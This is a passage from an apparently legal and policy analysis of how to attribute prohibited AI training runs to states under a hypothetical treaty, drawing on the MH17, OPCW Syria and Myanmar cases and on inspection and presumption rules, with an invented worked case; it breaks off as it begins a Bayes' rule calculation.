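A similar analysis could help show that an AI developer was secretly taking instructions from its government. Investigators might find that ministry employees administered the developer's cloud account, that somebody started the prohibited run from a ministry's IP address, and that the final settings matched a file on a ministry computer. Together these would be strong evidence that officials took part in the run. As with Facebook, however, a private company would hold most of the records, and the claimant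 would need its cooperation or a court order to get them.

Myanmar's army was legally an organ of the state, so connecting the pages to the army was enough to connect them to Myanmar. But if investigators proved that one private developer ran several supposedly independent AI laboratories, they would still need to prove that the government directed the developer.

### Forged and AI-generated evidence

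A rival government might forge an order to make an innocent state look guilty, and can make the forgery harder to detect by hiding it among many real files. *Tainted Leaks* (2017), a report by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats, describes how hackers stole emails from the journalist David Satter, altered some of the material and published it with genuine documents. An investigator therefore has to authenticate the particular message on which the case depends, not just a sample of the leak.

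AI has made it much easier to forge convincing recordings. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to belong to the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A colleague's statement that a recording "sounds exactly like the minister" would therefore not reliably authenticate it.

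Automatic detectors can also be unreliable on recent material. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues took detectors that had done well on older collections and tested them on real and fake material that had circulated online in 2024. Openly available detectors' scores on a standard measure of separating real items from fake ones fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match the researchers' estimate for expert human analysts. Newer generators may leave different traces, so a detector's test score from last year is weak evidence of how well it will judge a recording made today.

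Even a fairly accurate forgery detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose a leak contains 1,000 files, of which 10 are forged, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of the genuine files and 90% of the forged ones. It will flag nine forged files and 99 genuine ones. Investigators could use it to choose which files to examine first, but not to prove that any one of them was forged.

Whether an official sent a written order often matters more than whether AI generated the text, because an official might use a chatbot to draft a genuine order and a forger might type a false one by hand. Many email systems attach a digital signature called DKIM, which lets an investigator check that a message came through a particular organisation's server and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature does not prove which person sent the message, and anyone who stole the server's signing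 key could forge it. The investigator would also want to find the recipient's copy and check whether the company acted on the message.

Governments can also dismiss real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic on American voters in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when voters had read about it, but generally not when voters had seen it on video. Judges have more time and expert help than voters, but most evidence of state direction would be written, like the reports on which the tactic worked. A claimant should therefore expect the accused government to call a leaked order a forgery, and should keep the records needed to rebut that claim.

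### Losing access to company registries

Company registries can help to expose forgeries, for example by showing that a company named in a leaked contract did not exist on the date of signature. Investigators also search registries for directors and shareholders, but several governments have restricted access to ownership information.

In November 2022 the European Union's top court struck down a rule that gave the public access to registers of beneficial owners, because that access interfered too much with privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands quickly closed their registers to the public. A 2024 EU law gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and researchers whose work is connected with fighting money laundering or terrorist financing. Someone investigating a breach of an AI treaty might not qualify.

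In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their beneficial owners to a federal database. The database was never public, but officials who wanted to help a treaty investigation could have searched it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that users outside China were losing access to some Chinese corporate databases, which foreign researchers had used to trace shareholders.

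An investigator can still use copies of registry records that somebody saved before the registry closed, if there is a record of when and how they saved them. But to show who owned a developer during a later training run, the investigator would need a newer document from the company, one of its shareholders or a government willing to search its own records.

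## How treaty bodies investigate and decide

An AI treaty could set up its own body to gather evidence, so that a claimant would not have to depend on leaked files, closed registries or its own spies. The body might investigate a suspected breach, decide whether a state was responsible, or do both. Existing treaty bodies divide this work differently and require different levels of proof before they act.

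### The aviation council and flight MH17

On 12 May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found Russia responsible for the destruction of flight MH17. It was the first time the Council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between states. According to the American Society of International Law, Australia and the Netherlands brought the case in March 2022 under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. They relied on Article 3 *bis*, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

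The ICAO Council consists of 36 elected states, represented mostly by diplomats and aviation officials who take instructions from their governments. The Chicago Convention requires a majority of the members for a decision and bars a state from voting on its own dispute, but the allies of both sides may vote. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reports that a large majority supported the finding.

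The Council has no investigators of its own, so the parties had to supply the evidence. Australia and the Netherlands could draw on a criminal investigation they had run with Malaysia, Belgium and Ukraine. According to UN News (2025), the investigators concluded that the missile came from a Buk launcher brought from Russia to a farm field in separatist territory. In February 2023 they added that they had strong indications, but not conclusive evidence, that President Vladimir Putin had decided to supply the launcher. They suspended their work without identifying the crew that fired the missile.

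An investigation of an AI developer could easily end in the same position, with good evidence of where the chips came from but much less of who decided to use them for a prohibited run. The Council still found against Russia. The Chicago Convention sets no standard of proof for such disputes. ICAO announced that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", almost the same words that Article 53 of the International Court of Justice's Statute uses for cases in which one side does not appear. Russia had left the proceedings in June 2024, saying it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

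The Council issued its formal decision on 30 June 2025, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September. AP (2025) reported that Russia was contesting the Council's jurisdiction, the law it applied, its factual findings and its procedure. Russia also argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict and that investigators disregarded Russian evidence, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Under the Convention, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the Court rules.

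If the judges reach the facts, they will have to decide how much proof such a charge requires. A finding that satisfied a majority of governments might not satisfy the judges. The same problem would arise under an AI treaty that allowed appeals to the Court, unless the treaty body had already applied a standard of proof close to the Court's.

### The chemical weapons investigators

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, separates investigation from decision. During the Syrian civil war it first sent a mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint OPCW and UN team then named perpetrators until 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own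 staff identify those responsible in Syria.

The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, on three attacks in March 2017 around the town of Ltamenah. Syria refused to cooperate. The team interviewed witnesses and studied samples, remains of munitions, satellite images and medical records. It also considered whether somebody had staged the attacks. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian air force aircraft had dropped sarin on two days and chlorine on a third.

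The team had no written order, but it reasoned that attacks of such strategic importance would have needed orders from senior military commanders. This is a sensible inference about an air force, which does not normally choose its own targets or keep its own stock of sarin. The same inference would be much weaker for an AI developer, because companies often decide to train large models without asking the government.

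The member states make final findings of non-compliance. The team says that it cannot make them and that it is not a court. In July 2020 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council voted by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full membership voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Votes of this kind need a two-thirds majority, and abstentions do not count.

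The modest penalty helps to justify the standard. Reasonable grounds to believe that a state used sarin seem enough to take away its vote in the OPCW, but it is harder to argue that they would be enough to order the state to pay compensation.

### UN sanctions panels

The UN Security Council appoints panels of experts to find out who is breaking its sanctions. Their work resembles investigating an opaque AI developer, because they often have to discover which government a private company is acting for.

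In July 2016 a country intercepted 45 boxes of military radio equipment on their way from China to Eritrea. The labels carried the name of Glocom, a supplier that advertised an address in Malaysia. The panel on North Korea traced Glocom's suppliers, agents and bank accounts. In early 2017 it reported that Glocom was a front for the Pyongyang office of a Singapore company called Pan Systems, and linked that office to North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. Pan Systems said it had cut its ties with North Korea years earlier.

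The UN Security Council's sanctions panels have no fixed standard of proof. A Council working group recommended in 2006 that they rely on verified documents and, where possible, let those they accuse reply. The panels cannot search offices or compel anyone to testify. They can recommend that the Council's sanctions committee freeze a company's assets, but the committee consists of all 15 Council members and acts by consensus, so any member can block the proposal.

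The committee does sometimes act. In July 2013 Panama found Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar on a North Korean ship. The panel traced the voyage to Ocean Maritime Management, a Pyongyang shipping company, and a year later the committee put the company on its sanctions list. The company responded by renaming ships and changing their registered owners.

A sanctions panel mainly has to show who owns or runs a company and that it took part in forbidden trade. Evidence of the kind used against Glocom would be very useful for tracing who owns an opaque developer, but a claimant relying on Article 8 would still need to connect the intelligence agency to the particular training run.

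| | ICAO Council | OPCW in Syria | UN sanctions panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The states in dispute | The OPCW's own team | Independent experts |
| Who decides | 36 elected states | The Executive Council and the full membership | A committee of the 15 Security Council members |
| Vote | Majority of members | Two thirds | Consensus |
| Standard of proof | None in the treaty | Reasonable grounds to believe | No fixed standard |
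| Result | Finding against Russia, under appeal | Syria lost its vote in the OPCW | Asset freezes, if the committee agrees |

### How courts use these findings

An investigator who applies the "reasonable grounds" standard does not have to exclude every other explanation. The evidence might give reasonable grounds to believe that a ministry ordered a training run, even if it is also consistent with the company having acted alone. A court that needs fully conclusive evidence therefore can't adopt the investigator's conclusion, but it can examine the material behind it and apply its own standard.

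In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, The Gambia's case depended heavily on reports that a UN fact-finding mission published in 2018 and 2019. According to Opinio Juris, Myanmar argued to the Court that "no reliance can be placed" on the mission's findings because the mission had used a lower standard of proof.

Myanmar's lead counsel raised further objections on 16 January 2026 in *First Speech of Mr Christopher Staker* (2026). He argued that the mission had relied on hundreds of anonymous people, and that neither side knew who most of them were. Myanmar could not test what they had said, so in his view the judges could only accept the reports whole or reject them. He also said that the mission had worked quickly, without the powers or procedures of a court, and that its reports gave only one side of the story because Myanmar had not cooperated and had no duty to.

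Staker also used the IIMM's work to argue against The Gambia. He said that after more than seven years the IIMM, a body created to prepare evidence for courts, had supplied only 40 signed statements, and The Gambia had filed 12 of them. He accepted that UN reports can carry weight for some purposes, but said there was no precedent for using one like this to prove the central facts of a case with such a high standard of proof.

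The Gambia replied that, in the Bosnian case, the Court had given "considerable authority" to a UN Secretary-General's report on the fall of Srebrenica. Several intervening states added that UN investigators can be especially credible because they have no stake in the outcome.

The Court discussed these fact-finders in paragraphs 97 to 120 of its judgment. It treated the mission's reports with some caution, but did not accept Myanmar's argument that the mission's lower standard of proof made them useless. EJIL: Talk! points out that the IIMM had collected its evidence with the criminal standard in mind, and that the judges gave this evidence considerable weight.

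Myanmar's objection about anonymous witnesses is its strongest, because a government cannot show that a witness was mistaken or lying if it doesn't know who the witness was. The objection about one-sidedness is the weakest. If it succeeded, a state could make any report unusable by refusing to let the investigators in.

The IIMM's methods suggest a way to answer the objection about anonymity without exposing every source. It shared only material whose providers had agreed, after checking that disclosure would not put anyone at risk, and it redacted details where necessary. Signed statements gave the judges more specific evidence than a mission's summary of what unnamed people had said.

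Such evidence can carry more weight when judges have questioned the witnesses. In *DRC v. Uganda*, the Court gave special attention to testimony collected by a Ugandan judicial commission, because experienced judges had examined people directly involved. An AI inspectorate could likewise ask an independent judge to question a developer's engineers in private and keep a sealed record of their names.

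A treaty body could also report how strong the evidence was for each fact, rather than giving a single verdict. It might find that the run certainly exceeded the limit, that officials probably knew about it, and that there were only reasonable grounds to believe they had ordered it. A court could then rely on the first conclusion and look for more evidence on the third.

### What AI proposals say about suspicious signs

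Baker and colleagues divide the checking of an AI agreement into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and they have to look for undeclared uses. A suspicious sign in the first task might be a data centre that uses too much power for the work it has reported. In the second, it might be a large delivery of chips to an address where no data centre is supposed to exist.

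Either sign could have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty meter or a warehouse full of spare parts. Baker and colleagues want several largely independent methods of checking, so that the weaknesses of one do not undermine the others. They expect that states could evade the methods that rely on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews could be available much sooner, but whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing those people are.

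They also discuss states that refuse to cooperate. A treaty could define refusal as a procedural violation, and other states could presume that it concealed a substantive one. They note that this happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Treating refusal as a violation is sound, but the presumption needs care when the developer is private, because a government that keeps inspectors out may be hiding a run that it tolerated but did not direct.

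*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, track AI chips, and require monitoring of clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its technical body could inspect sites that a member suspected. Because the threshold for monitoring clusters is so low, inspectors would have to deal with many small clusters and probably many false alarms.

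Older treaties offer tested wording for escalating a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can ask another to explain a doubtful situation and should receive an answer within ten days. If it is still dissatisfied, it can demand a "challenge inspection", which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members vote for it.

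The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is better for AI, because an accused government would need support from many other states to stop an inspection. But no state has requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or because the accused state might retaliate. An AI treaty should therefore let its inspectorate open inquiries without a request from a state.

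### A staged design

A treaty could require more proof as the consequences for the accused state became more serious.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Who decides | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A specific and credible sign of a breach | The head of the inspectorate | Questions to the government and company; an order to preserve records |
| Inspection | Reasonable grounds to believe that a breach occurred | The inspectorate, unless three quarters of a council of member states object | Site visits, interviews and a short pause in the suspected run |
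| Finding against the state | Evidence that leaves no other reasonable explanation | A panel of independent judges | A ruling that the state was responsible; reparation; loss of treaty rights |

A low standard is suitable for the first stage because most early alarms will be false. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 data centres, one of which is hiding a prohibited run. A test detects 90% of violations but flags 5% of compliant sites. It will probably flag the site in violation and about ten compliant ones, so a flagged site has about an 8% chance of being in violation. If a second, equally accurate and independent test also flags the site, that chance rises to 62%. If a third does too, it rises to 97%.

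Real tests are rarely independent. If the first two use readings from the same faulty meter, the second adds almost no evidence. Even three perfect tests would establish only that the run took place, not that a minister had asked for it.

The inquiry stage should therefore protect evidence about the government as well as the company. When the head of the inspectorate writes to ask about unexplained power use, he or she could also require both the government and the company to preserve their correspondence about the project. An innocent government would lose little by complying, and might clear itself within days by producing a licence for a smaller run.

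Temporary measures need stronger grounds because mistakes are expensive. A 30-day pause on 100,000 chips that cost $2 per hour each would cost a developer $144 million. The treaty could limit a pause to a week unless the inspectors found more evidence, and compensate a company that turned out to have complied. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement when the equipment that monitors chips could also shut them down.

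At the final stage, the panel would have to decide separately whether the run broke the limit and whether the state was responsible for it. Certainty about the first question should not make up for doubt about the second. If the panel could not attribute the run to the state, it might still find that the government had failed in its duty to prevent it. The body could order the government to stop the company in the meantime.

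### Votes, vetoes, access and delay

Russia called ICAO's finding the product of "opportunistic political motives" and objected that the Netherlands, an interested party, had led the investigation, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025). The second objection identifies a real weakness even if the investigation was sound, because the same government investigated the crash and brought the case, and other governments then decided it. Russia had lost its Council seat in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and in September 2025 it fell six votes short of winning one back, according to GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*.

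Voting on AI could be at least as political. Only a few states are home to leading developers, and many other states depend on those few for chips, models or military protection. A small country might hesitate to vote against a government whose companies run its hospitals' software. Independent judges would reduce this pressure, but governments would still have to appoint them. Since 2017, the United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019.

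A veto can end an investigation. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea, although 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to renew it. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement that October. It can publish its findings, but it has no UN mandate, and all of its members are critics of North Korea. An AI treaty should make its inspectorate permanent, so that it doesn't depend on renewal votes.

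Investigators also need access to evidence, which no voting rule can guarantee. Even without access to the sites, investigators of the attacks in Syria could examine munitions and blood samples that had left the country. The best evidence from a training run is on servers, which the company can wipe. Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the suspected site. A company could easily delete its logs in that time, so an AI treaty would need to ensure that copies were in safe storage before any dispute began.

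The OPCW team reported on Ltamenah three years after the attacks, and member states took another year to suspend Syria's vote. ICAO's Council decided the MH17 case nearly eleven years after the aircraft was destroyed. A large training run may last 90 days, and once it ends, the developer can copy the finished model in minutes. The treaty could therefore set deadlines of days for the first two stages and allow the panel a year or more to decide whether the state was responsible, since an early finding based on weak evidence might not survive an appeal.

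## Treaty rules that reduce what has to be proved

Even with a year to investigate, a panel may never find out who ordered a training run. An AI treaty can make the answer less important by changing what the panel has to decide. States can agree on special rules in place of the general law of attribution, and some existing treaties already make governments responsible for what private companies do, without proof of an order. An AI treaty could combine several such rules.

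| Rule | Possible wording | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Outright responsibility | "Each party is responsible for training runs by companies under its jurisdiction as if they were its own." | The run exceeded the limit, and the company was under that state's jurisdiction |
| Duty to prevent | "Each party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent runs above the limit." | The government knew or should have known of the risk and did too little about it |
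| Presumption of state direction | "If a party holds most of a developer's votes and refuses an inspection, the panel shall presume that it directed the run, unless it proves otherwise." | The run took place, and the facts that trigger the presumption are true |
| Advance disclosure | "Each party shall declare large runs, their owners and their funders in advance. If it does not, the panel may decide on the facts available." | The government owed a declaration and left it out or falsified it |

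### Making the state answer outright

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union proposed that only states be allowed to operate in space, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. Their compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), under which states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The state must also authorise private space activities and supervise them continuously.

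Lawyers usually read Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as making a satellite company's conduct the state's own for the purposes of the treaty. Some read it more narrowly, as a duty to make companies comply, so that a state is responsible only if it fails to do so. No international court has settled the question. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by, for example, making a state responsible for its private developers' acts "as if they were its own".

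An American case shows the difference the usual reading of Article VI makes. In January 2018 a Californian start-up, Swarm Technologies, put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, although the US communications regulator had refused permission the month before because they might be too small to track. The regulator later made the company pay a $900,000 penalty. Under the International Law Commission's Article 8, the refusal would be excellent evidence that the United States had not directed the launch. But the United States would still have had to answer under Article VI for any breach of the treaty caused by the satellites.

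Under such a rule in an AI treaty, a claimant would still have to connect the run to a particular state. The Outer Space Treaty does not define "national activities", and a developer may be registered in one country while its chips are in another. The 1972 Liability Convention, which covers damage caused by space objects, handles a similar problem by treating as a "launching state" any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch. The victim can claim the full amount from any of them. An AI treaty could likewise make both the developer's home state and the state hosting the chips responsible, and leave them to divide the cost.

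The Liability Convention also makes a launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million. Because the satellite belonged to the Soviet state, the case did not test whether a government would pay for a private company's accident.

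Governments will object that they cannot watch every company, because a training run, unlike a rocket launch, looks much like any other use of a data centre. The usual reply is that a government can require licences, make companies carry insurance and recover its losses from them, and that it will do this more carefully if it is responsible for the result. That reply is strongest for runs large enough to notice, so drafters could limit outright responsibility to what Baker and colleagues call large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

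### A duty to prevent

A less demanding rule holds the state responsible only for its own failure to stop the company. The claimant must show what officials knew and what they could have done, but not that they wanted the run.

The fullest account of such a duty comes from seabed mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may explore or mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, was sponsoring a company and feared that it could not pay if the company caused serious damage. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, what legal responsibilities sponsoring states have.

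The Chamber answered unanimously in February 2011 that a sponsoring state must use adequate means and "do the utmost" to make the company comply, but does not have to guarantee compliance. The state needs laws and a way of enforcing them, and a contract with the company is not enough. The Chamber expected more care for riskier activities and said the standard could rise as knowledge improved. It also held developing states to the same general duties as rich ones, because companies might otherwise look for sponsors with weak rules. An AI developer could similarly seek weak rules by renting chips in a country with no real regulator.

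The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to private companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state may be responsible for failing to regulate the greenhouse gas emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. The Court explained that the wrong is the state's own failure to regulate, so nobody has to attribute the companies' emissions to the state. The Court called the required standard of care stringent, although what a state must do to meet it depends partly on that state's capabilities.

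Advisory opinions are not binding, and both of these concerned environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is grave. If they are right, even a state outside the treaty would have some duty to act. But lawyers disagree about the principle's legal status, and it would not determine how much computation a government should allow.

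In its binding judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the ICJ considered the duty to prevent genocide separately from the duty not to commit it (paras. 471–488). According to Amos (2026), in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, the judges held that Myanmar took no preventive action even though it knew, or should have known, that there was a serious danger of genocide. The breach concerned civilians who had joined the attacks, and The Gambia did not have to prove that the army had ordered them to.

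This case was easier than an AI regulator's would be, because Myanmar's soldiers were beside the civilians and could see what the civilians were doing, while a regulator may have only a developer's paperwork. If the treaty let any member send a government a formal warning about a suspected run, that government could hardly say it had no reason to investigate.

The timing of the breach also matters. In 2007 the Court said a state could be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide took place. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the Myanmar judgment as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. An AI treaty should say expressly that a government breaches its duty by ignoring a serious risk, so that other members can act before the developer finishes the model.

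A duty to take "reasonable measures" is vague, and a state could pass an impressive law and never enforce it. Drafters can largely address this by listing minimum measures, such as a licence for every large run, a register of AI chips, regular inspections and protection for whistleblowers. The votes in the Myanmar case suggest that breaches of specific duties are easier to prove, since judges who disagree about a government's intentions can still agree that a law does not exist. The judges split 9 to 6 on both committing and failing to prevent genocide, but *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports votes of 11 to 4 that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible and 14 to 1 that it had not passed the laws the Genocide Convention requires.

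### Presuming state direction

Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant proves one fact, the panel must treat a second fact as proved unless the accused state disproves it. This goes further than an ordinary adverse inference, which judges may decline to draw.

When the US Department of Commerce investigates whether companies in China or Vietnam are selling goods in America at unfairly low prices, it presumes that the government controls every exporter, and it applies one rate of duty to them all. An exporter can obtain its own rate by showing that it sets its prices, negotiates its contracts, chooses its managers and decides what to do with its profits. An American appeals court upheld the presumption in 1997, partly because exporters have the best access to the relevant evidence.

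The European Union had a similar rule, which China challenged at the World Trade Organization. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the rule because nothing in the WTO agreements allowed investigators to start from that presumption. A panel under an AI treaty would probably face the same challenge if it adopted a presumption on its own, so the drafters would need to write the presumption into the treaty.

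Governments have accepted presumptions against themselves before. Under the WTO's 1995 subsidies agreement, a subsidy that exceeded 5% of a product's value was presumed to have seriously harmed other members. The subsidising government could rebut this by showing that the harm had not occurred. But the rule lapsed after five years because members did not extend it.

An AI treaty would be safer if it required two triggers together, for example majority control and a refusal of inspection that continued after the panel had offered to send a neutral expert. Either trigger alone could occur without state direction. A state may hold most of a developer's votes without having discussed the training run, and it may refuse an inspection to protect military secrets or to hide a run that it only tolerated. Drafters should also measure control by votes rather than economic shares, and include golden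 shares.

The main objection is that an innocent government would have to prove that it gave no order. It could not check what every official remembers, but it could produce the developer's board minutes, its own correspondence with the company and any licence for a smaller run. The government can obtain these records far more easily than the claimant can. Evidence that it stopped the run promptly and prosecuted the managers would also help.

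A presumption would still produce some wrong findings. Suppose 100 prohibited runs meet the triggers, and governments directed 70 of them. Without a presumption, claimants might prove only 15 of the 70. With one, perhaps 20 of the 30 innocent governments clear themselves, and 10 guilty ones avoid blame by producing misleading records. The panel then blames 60 guilty governments and 10 innocent ones, so one in seven findings against a government is wrong. That error rate might be tolerable if the consequence were extra inspections, but not if it were a large compensation order or a public finding that the government had lied.

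### Disclosure and the price of silence

A treaty could also require states to provide evidence before any dispute begins. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare private chemical plants as well as their own. For example, a state must declare a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of certain ordinary organic chemicals in a year, even if nobody suspects the plant of making weapons.

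For a training run above a chosen size, the government could declare the developer's owners and their votes, its main funders, the number and location of the chips, and the planned amount of computation. To protect trade secrets, the inspectorate could keep the declaration sealed unless a dispute arose. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that would help check whether declarations were complete. Measurements such as a data centre's power use would provide an estimate of its computation to compare with the amount declared.

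Disclosure duties work badly when ignoring them has no consequences. WTO members must regularly report their subsidies, but about half routinely miss the deadline. In 2011 the United States resorted to reporting some 200 Chinese programmes itself.

Trade investigators have a stronger rule for individual cases. If a company or government refuses necessary information, or does not provide it within a reasonable time, investigators may decide on the "facts available". Under the WTO's rules on unfairly low prices, they should warn the party of this in advance and take special care with second-hand information. The same rules recognize that a party that does not cooperate may get a worse result than one that does.

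The WTO's Appellate Body has limited this power. Investigators must choose facts that reasonably replace the missing information, and may not use the rule simply to punish silence. In 2020, in a case Canada brought over glossy paper, it ruled against an American practice of treating any government help a company had failed to report as an unlawful kind of subsidy, because the failure to report the help did not establish what kind it was.

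The same limit on inference would apply in a case about an AI developer. If a government left a funder off its declaration, the panel could use bank records to establish who had supplied the money, but it could not conclude from this that the funder had ordered the run. The treaty should therefore require governments to disclose any direction they gave, perhaps by declaring every instruction or request that their officials made to the developer about the size of the run. If an undeclared message later came to light, the claimant could prove a breach without showing that the message had caused the developer to exceed the size limit.

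A government that planned to cheat would file a false declaration, but that would commit it to a specific account signed by a named official. A single authentic document could then disprove that account. An honest government would have a record from before the dispute, which would be more persuasive than a later denial.

### What these rules cost

States may refuse to join a treaty that makes them responsible for what companies do. More than 110 have accepted the Outer Space Treaty, but its drafters wrote it when governments carried out nearly all space activity, so responsibility for companies must have seemed a small commitment. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would know that private developers already train the largest models. Losing one important member could do more damage than a weak rule. The United States refused to sign the Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982 because of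 its seabed mining rules, and it has still not joined, even though other governments agreed to rewrite many of those rules in 1994.

Governments would probably accept disclosure rules and a duty to prevent most readily, since a government that behaved well could expect to comply with both. States that own shares in developers would be more reluctant to accept a presumption. Drafters could put it in an optional protocol, but the states most likely to direct a developer would be the least likely to sign.

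Innocent governments would run the greatest risk under outright responsibility. A small state might host a foreign company's data centre but have no engineers who could tell what the chips were doing. The developer's home state might have the engineers but no right to enter the building. A fairer rule would make each state answer for what it could control. The host would answer for access to the site, and the home state for the company's licence and records. Both would be required to share information. The inspectorate could also lend engineers to states that had none.

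A government that secretly ordered a run may be content with a finding that it merely failed to prevent it, because that suggests incompetence rather than bad faith and may cost very little. In 2007 the Court gave Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the killings. States that sponsor seabed mining also pay only if the claimant proves damage and a causal link to the sponsor's failure. Damage can therefore go uncompensated when a company cannot pay and its sponsor has done nothing wrong, and the Chamber suggested a trust fund to cover this.

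An AI treaty could make it less useful for a government to plead incompetence by tying the main consequences to the training run itself. Whether the government ordered the run or only neglected to stop it, it would have to shut the run down, have the company delete or lock away the model, and accept closer inspection. Proof of an order could bring further penalties, such as the loss of voting rights. The claimant would still have a reason to look for evidence of an order, but the other members could deal with the model without waiting for it.

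## A worked case

Halvik is an invented company that develops AI models in an unnamed state. The state has joined a treaty that limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. In March, the treaty's inspectorate notices that Halvik's data centre used far more electricity over the winter than its declared work would need. Inspectors visit in April, with the government's permission, and copy the training logs. The logs record a single run, from 1 November to 28 February, that used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, four times the limit.

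Halvik admits the breach, and its government says it gave no orders. Halvik's plans show that on 10 September it intended to stay just below the limit, and that by 15 October it had decided to go far above it. The inspectors therefore want to know what officials said to the company during those five weeks. They have four pieces of evidence.

### The evidence against the government

A government investment fund owns 70% of a holding company, which owns 60% of Halvik. The fund's indirect stake is 42%, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. The government therefore had a way to influence Halvik, but the fund may have bought the shares for profit and never discussed the run. The board minutes for September and October would help settle this, as would any messages between the industry ministry and the fund's representative on the board. The shareholding would matter a great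 deal if the representative proposed the larger run after a call from the ministry, but hardly at all if he or she first heard of the run in November.

The state also rations electricity from its crowded grid. In October the energy ministry moved Halvik to the front of the queue and gave it 150 megawatts for 120 days. Officials clearly helped the project and knew it was large. But the ministry may favour every AI company, and the officials who run the queue may never have thought about the treaty. The inspectors should compare Halvik's treatment with that of other developers and find out who asked for the priority. A request from Halvik would be ordinary business, but a request from the industry ministry on Halvik's behalf, made before the company had decided to enlarge the run, would be much stronger evidence of state direction.

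Another treaty member has given the inspectorate a two-page intelligence report. According to that member's analysts, an official at the industry ministry told Halvik's chief executive in early October to exceed the limit. If true, this is state direction. But the analysts have not released the recording or named the source, who may have misheard the conversation or invented it. The accusing state is also home to one of Halvik's competitors. A neutral expert could examine the original material, and the inspectors could check whether the official and the chief executive met or spoke that week.

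Finally, the government refused in May to let the inspectors read the industry ministry's correspondence with Halvik from the five weeks in question, though it let them into the data centre. It also turned down a neutral expert. Such a narrow refusal suggests that the letters contain something damaging, but they might instead concern a secret military contract or show that officials merely tolerated the run. Halvik probably has its own copies, and some of its staff may have read them.

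Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared run at a known data centre, including the engineers who worked on it, the staff who manage the chips, and the officials and executives who discussed, ordered or coordinated the violation. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, so the inspectors have a good chance of finding someone who will talk about the run, but far fewer people would have seen an order for it.

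The inspectorate could reach those few through a procedure that Baker and colleagues propose for whistleblowers. The company regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured, and every visit lasts equally long, so the company can't tell who has spoken. Rewards would encourage people to come forward, but also to lie, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can independently confirm an allegation.

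### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

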